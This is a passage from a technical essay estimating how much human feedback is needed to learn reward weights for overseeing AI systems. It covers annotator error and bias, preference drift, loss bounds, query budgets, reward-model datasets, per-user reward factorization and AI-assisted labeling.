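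*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that in MultiPref, crowd workers and experts disagreed about as often when the two language models being compared were far apart in overall quality as when they were close. This seems to contradict the near-tie pattern, but the gap between models is a poor measure of the gap between two responses, because a better model can still give a worse answer to a particular prompt.

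Jha also looked at 2,885 MultiPref comparisons in which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Random mistakes could produce this result even without a systematic difference between experts and crowd workers. If we ignore ties and suppose that all four people make independent errors 18% of the time, the groups will pick opposite winners in about 9% of the cases where each pair agrees. An 18% error rate is close to the one estimated from repeated judgments of chatbot responses.

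Many disagreements reflect different preferences rather than mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. In the samples of these that they examined, more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. If one person wants a short response and another wants a long one, they have different true weights. A learner that pools their answers will encounter contradictions even if neither person makes a mistake, and repeating the questions won't resolve them.

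### Errors that lean one way

The clearest recent evidence that people's errors share a direction comes from Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of PluriHarms. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency leans toward permissive judgments. However, the scale could explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

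Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, isolated a cause of error more directly by using language models to write responses that varied in assertiveness. The assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people thought they saw, so a learner that relies on such judgments gets answers with a consistent bias. They also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

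### Preferences that move

All the guarantees also assume that w* stays fixed during the search. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's 60 answers and found that a person's models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), and some disagreement is inevitable between models fitted to so few noisy answers.

The prediction errors are stronger evidence. A neural network trained on a person's own choices was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people with the least stable answers and models than for the 147 most stable people. In three of the four sessions tested, its predictions for the unstable group also got worse as more questions passed since training. Some of these people may have grown tired, and others may have changed their minds after thinking about the choices. Under a bound based on the corruption count C,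 every answer that reflects a new preference would count as false. A strict cutting-plane learner might already have discarded the weights the person now holds.

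## How much human feedback oversight would need

If a company wants people to oversee a system by teaching it what they value, the number of answers the company must pay for depends mainly on how many reward weights there are, how accurate they must be, and how often people answer wrongly.

### From weights to decisions

Let ŵ be the learned weights, within ε of w*, and let B be the length of the longest feature vector among the possible outcomes. The learner picks x̂, the best outcome under ŵ, while the person would have picked x*. Since ŵ·(x* − x̂) ≤ 0, the person's loss is

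w*·(x* − x̂) ≤ (w* − ŵ)·(x* − x̂) ≤ ε‖x* − x̂‖ ≤ 2εB.

If w* has length 1 and B is 1, values run from −1 to 1, and an error of 0.05 in the weights can reduce the value of each decision by at most 0.1. This holds for any set of outcomes, including ones nobody considered during training, as long as their feature vectors have length at most B.

The bound also assumes that the learner finds the best outcome under ŵ. If the chosen outcome falls short of the best under ŵ, the shortfall adds to the loss. The length of the weight vector, which comparisons don't reveal, matters when the learner is a neural network that improves by trial and error. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every output correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives the policy's typical outputs almost the same reward.

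A reward model that is only accurate on average has no such guarantee. Developers usually train a language model to score well while penalizing it for moving away from its original behavior. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/temperature), where the temperature sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about every response except one, whose original probability was one in a million, and overrates that one by 20 times the temperature. The average error is then 0.00002 times the temperature, which no test on typical responses would detect. But e²⁰ is about 485 million, so if all the other responses have equal rewards, the trained model gives the overrated one 99.8% of the time. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore judges a reward model by the true reward of the policy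 it produces instead of by its prediction error.

More data of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers reward models that can't represent the human reward exactly. The reward model that best fits the original policy's responses stops being the best fit once training changes the policy, so training can miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons.

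*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result about the policy itself. If the situations that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one are rare in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still be nearly optimal on average. For example, if these situations make up 0.1% of training and failing in one adds at most 1 to the loss, pursuing the wrong goal raises the average loss by at most 0.001. A policy that nearly minimizes its worst-case expected loss can't fail in this way. The bound on weights gives the same kind of protection because it limits the loss in every situation.

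### Budgets for 6, 100 and 4,096 weights

The transplant study had six weights, and the sepsis example had 100. For language models, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used an existing reward model that describes each response with 4,096 numbers. The table gives the counts for ε = 0.05.

| Source of the count | 6 weights | 100 weights | 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, exact answers: minimum for any method | 13 | 264 | 10,900 |
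| Comparisons, exact answers: bisection in planes | 61 | 1,387 | 65,521 |
| The same bisection, 20% of answers false | 610 | 18,500 | 1.2 million |
| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry answers: minimum for unbiased estimates | 400 | 157,000 | 268 million |
| Corrections, center of gravity | 57 | 955 | 39,100 |
| Corrections, ellipsoid method | 443 | 135,000 | 287 million |

The first two rows come from the formulas of Scheinberg and Xiong. The count based on covering the sphere with caps raises the first row to 25, 433 and about 17,700. The third row assumes each question is repeated until one answer leads by enough to keep the total risk of failure at 5%. This takes ten answers per question with six weights and 18 with 4,096, because more weights require more questions, which lowers the risk of error allowed on each. The fourth row uses the Fisher-information formula with βD = 10, as in the earlier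 examples of near-ties, and grows like 1/ε².

The last row is the mistake bound of Amin and colleagues, and the row above it uses the same argument with the center of gravity. In these two rows, ε is the loss the person tolerates per decision, not an error in the weights. The count excludes decisions that the person inspects and accepts.

These counts also depend on people demonstrating complete policies. If people demonstrate single runs instead, Amin and colleagues' formula gives 124 demonstrations per cut for six states, ε = 0.05 and a 5% risk of failure. At that rate, 443 corrections would require more than 50,000 demonstrations.

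At one minute per answer, 61 comparisons take about an hour, 18,500 take about two months of full-time work, and the 268 million in the fourth row would take more than 2,000 working years. One person could complete the smallest problem, although about half the participants in the transplant study gave up before finishing, and those who finished answered about 40 questions. The largest problem is too large for any individual to complete, even if every answer were exact.

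### Why the number of weights matters most

When answers are exact, greater accuracy requires relatively few extra comparisons. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.005 adds about 3.3 comparisons per free weight, which slightly more than doubles the number in the first row. Going from 100 weights to 4,096 multiplies that number by 41.

The choice of center also matters, especially in large problems. Switching from the ellipsoid to the center of gravity divides the bound on corrections by 8 with six weights and by about 7,300 with 4,096. But a learner can get this reduction only once, it requires more computation, and no center can bring the number of corrections below order d log(1/ε). Reducing the number of weights from 4,096 to six divides the ellipsoid bound by almost 650,000.

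The minimum number of Bradley-Terry answers grows with the square of the number of free weights, d − 1, whichever center the learner uses. Each answer gives limited information, which must cover d − 1 directions. The errors in those directions also add up, so each error has to be smaller. Each effect contributes a factor of d − 1.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that achieves the same rate. The learner scores the answers to a collection of questions. Before asking anyone, it computes how often to ask each question so that people's responses will carry information about every direction. It does this by maximizing the determinant of the average of vvᵀ, where v runs over the differences in features that each question shows. By a classical theorem, which the paper extends to lists of answers, this also minimizes the largest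 uncertainty about any one question. With d weights, the plan never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different questions, which is 21 for six weights and 8.4 million for 4,096.

For noisy ratings, the largest squared prediction error after n questions is provably of order d²/n, up to logarithms, and similar results hold for rankings. Asking questions at random can be much worse. If only one question in 1,000 involves some feature, random selection asks it about once every 1,000 rounds, and the error bound grows by a factor of 1,000.

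The rate improves to d/n if the learner only has to score a limited list of known answers. With 4,096 weights, this could reduce the feedback needed by a factor of thousands. But the guarantee would no longer cover outcomes that aren't on the list, which are the ones an overseer of a capable system would most want it to cover.

### What developers of language models collect

Preference datasets for language models are large, but people label only part of them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs of responses from public sources and trained their reward models on 26 million of them. About one million pairs came from a first stage in which people and language models shared the labeling. In the second stage, language models and the reward models did all the checking.

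The first stage partly resembles active learning. In each of eight rounds, the team tested the current reward model on human-labeled pairs, then searched for similar unlabeled pairs. It retrieved up to eight for each pair the model got wrong and fewer where the model was confidently right. Language models then labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled examples in their prompts. This process focuses labeling on the reward model's known mistakes, whereas a cutting-plane method selects questions on which the surviving candidates disagree.

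The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set brought no improvement. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

These numbers fall between the rows of the table for 4,096 weights, but the comparison is rough. The developers train the whole network, so there are billions of unknowns, and pretraining has already determined much of what the network represents. The benchmarks also mostly measure how often a model ranks the right response first in a fixed collection. If differences between responses pointed in random directions, weights with an error of 0.05 would misrank only 1.6% of pairs, and much worse weights could still score well. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the weights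 are accurate in directions the benchmark rarely tests.

### A few weights per person

An approach that needs less human feedback is to learn a small set of features from many people, then find each new person's weights for those features. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) models a person's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards, such as one for formal language and one for brevity. In the paper's tests on the PRISM dataset, extended with simulated judgments, using more than six base rewards brought little improvement.

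Their rule for choosing questions closely resembles the analytic-center method. They fit the new person's weights with a Bradley-Terry model, compute the matrix of second derivatives of the fit, and find the direction in which that matrix is smallest, which is where the answers so far constrain the weights least. They then generate two responses whose base rewards differ along that direction. Unlike in the analytic-center method, the curvature comes from the probabilities of the answers instead of a barrier, so no answer ever removes a candidate, and the two responses don't have to tie under the current estimate. In their experiments, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

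In another test of the method, 28 volunteers each answered 15 questions, then judged 15 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer's learned weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

Fifteen answers can't determine six weights accurately. With the sensitivity assumed in the table, an unbiased estimate would have a typical error of at least 0.26, about five times the target. The volunteers' preferences show that rough weights are useful for matching someone's taste in style, but a system that makes consequential decisions would need a much smaller error. Reducing the error fivefold takes about 25 times as many answers like these.

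Bose and colleagues used even fewer answers. Their method multiplies the 4,096 numbers by a shared matrix to get a few base rewards, then fits each person's weights on those rewards. On PRISM, they had an average of fewer than four comparisons per person for 643 new users. The fitted rewards predicted 71% of these users' other choices, compared with 61% for a single reward fitted to everyone.

The other dimensions still matter, because earlier users' answers have to determine the shared matrix, which has 24,576 entries when there are six base rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues' method needs several people to judge the same pair. They note that most available datasets don't have this, so they used language models to simulate users for much of their training data. A new person may also care about something that no base reward measures. If that part of w* has length 0.3, the learned weights will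 be off by at least 0.3 however many questions the person answers.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes both methods for representing a person by a single point, with no measure of uncertainty. After four answers, many quite different weights remain plausible. A learner that kept all of them could detect when they lead to different decisions and ask the person before choosing.

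### Where the counts stop applying

The budgets assume that someone has already found the right features. For a driving task, Shi and Knox describe a process in which people list their objectives and keep asking why each one matters, so that "avoid tolls" becomes "minimize cost." They then choose something measurable for each objective, such as peak acceleration as a sign of collisions, and remove redundant measures. Shi and Knox expect few features to remain. The query count excludes this work, which could well be the larger part of the human work for an AI system with broad responsibilities.

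More answers can't make up for features that leave out part of what the person values. Suppose the person's true reward is w*·x plus a part that the features miss, worth at most G in either direction. The earlier argument then bounds the loss by 2εB + 2G. Comparisons can shrink ε but not G. If a car's features don't include whether it boxes in the neighbors' cars, a reward with perfect weights will still permit it.

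New situations can add features. If the learner knows that a feature is new, the extra feedback needed is modest. At 100 weights, each additional weight adds about three comparisons to the minimum for exact answers, about 14 comparisons to bisection in planes, and about 2,800 corrections to the ellipsoid bound. The danger is a new feature that nobody recognizes, such as seasickness on the travel app's first ferry trip.

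Preferences also change, so the learner needs more answers over time to keep its estimate accurate. Suppose it knows the weights to within 0.05, and over a month they can drift by 0.01 in any direction. The radius of the candidate region grows by 20%, which multiplies its volume by 1.2^(d−1). An exact answer can at best halve that volume on average, so the learner needs at least 0.26 answers per free weight each month to regain its earlier precision. This is one or two answers for six weights, 26 for 100 and almost 1,100 for 4,096. Unreliable answers would raise these numbers as they do in the table.

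Learning each person's weights takes a separate set of answers. For a million users with six weights each, even the minimum of 13 exact answers per user adds up to 13 million. Pooling the answers reduces the number needed but produces one set of weights that may fit few of the users well. Even if everyone's weights were known exactly, someone would still have to decide how a shared system should balance them. The transplant study averaged them, which is a choice about fairness that none of its comparisons tested.

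Finally, people have to understand what they are judging, since more answers can't make up for a harm that evaluators don't see. Amin and colleagues suggest that people could stop supervising once the learner has identified the weights. That would be safe only if they could see everything that mattered while giving corrections. For a system that writes more code than anyone can read, that assumption is stronger than any in the table.

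### Help from AI assistants

AI systems could help people judge responses by running code, looking up claims or pointing out errors in long answers. The person would still decide which response is better.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested this by having the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs in different ways. They then trained a reward model on each set and compared its average benchmark score with the starting model's 71.0.

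| What the annotators had | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a language model's notes on the task and on what a good response needs | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the effect of the notes alone is uncertain. The gain from the full procedure is too large to be explained by that difference. The procedure required annotators to do a search for factual questions and run the code for programming ones, and it didn't allow them to leave the decision to a language model. In a separate test, pairs checked only by language models improved the score by just 0.1. Models available in late 2026 are much stronger than the ones in that test, so they might do better alone.

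This kind of help reduces errors about what the outcome is. If a person prefers a confident answer because they haven't noticed that it is false, a search can reveal the mistake. Some of these errors are random, and removing them lowers the number of answers needed. If the share of false answers fell from 20% to 10%, the bisection budget for 100 weights would drop from 18,500 to about 8,700. Other errors are consistent biases, which extra answers can't remove, so correcting them is worth more. The experiment measured benchmark scores instead of the annotators' errors, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting each kind.

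An assistant can't settle a choice between two outcomes that the person understands and values almost equally, and it doesn't reduce real disagreement between people. It may point out a feature that the designers left out of the reward, but someone still has to add it.

Assistance can also introduce bias. If thousands of annotators use the same assistant and it overlooks the same flaw every time, their errors will no longer be independent, and a majority vote will confirm the mistake. The risk is greatest when the assistant resembles the system under review, since both may have the same blind spots. Developers can check for this by planting flaws in some pairs and measuring how often annotators find them with and without help. That would give a direct estimate of the error rate to use in the budget, at least for the kinds of flaw the developers thought to plant.
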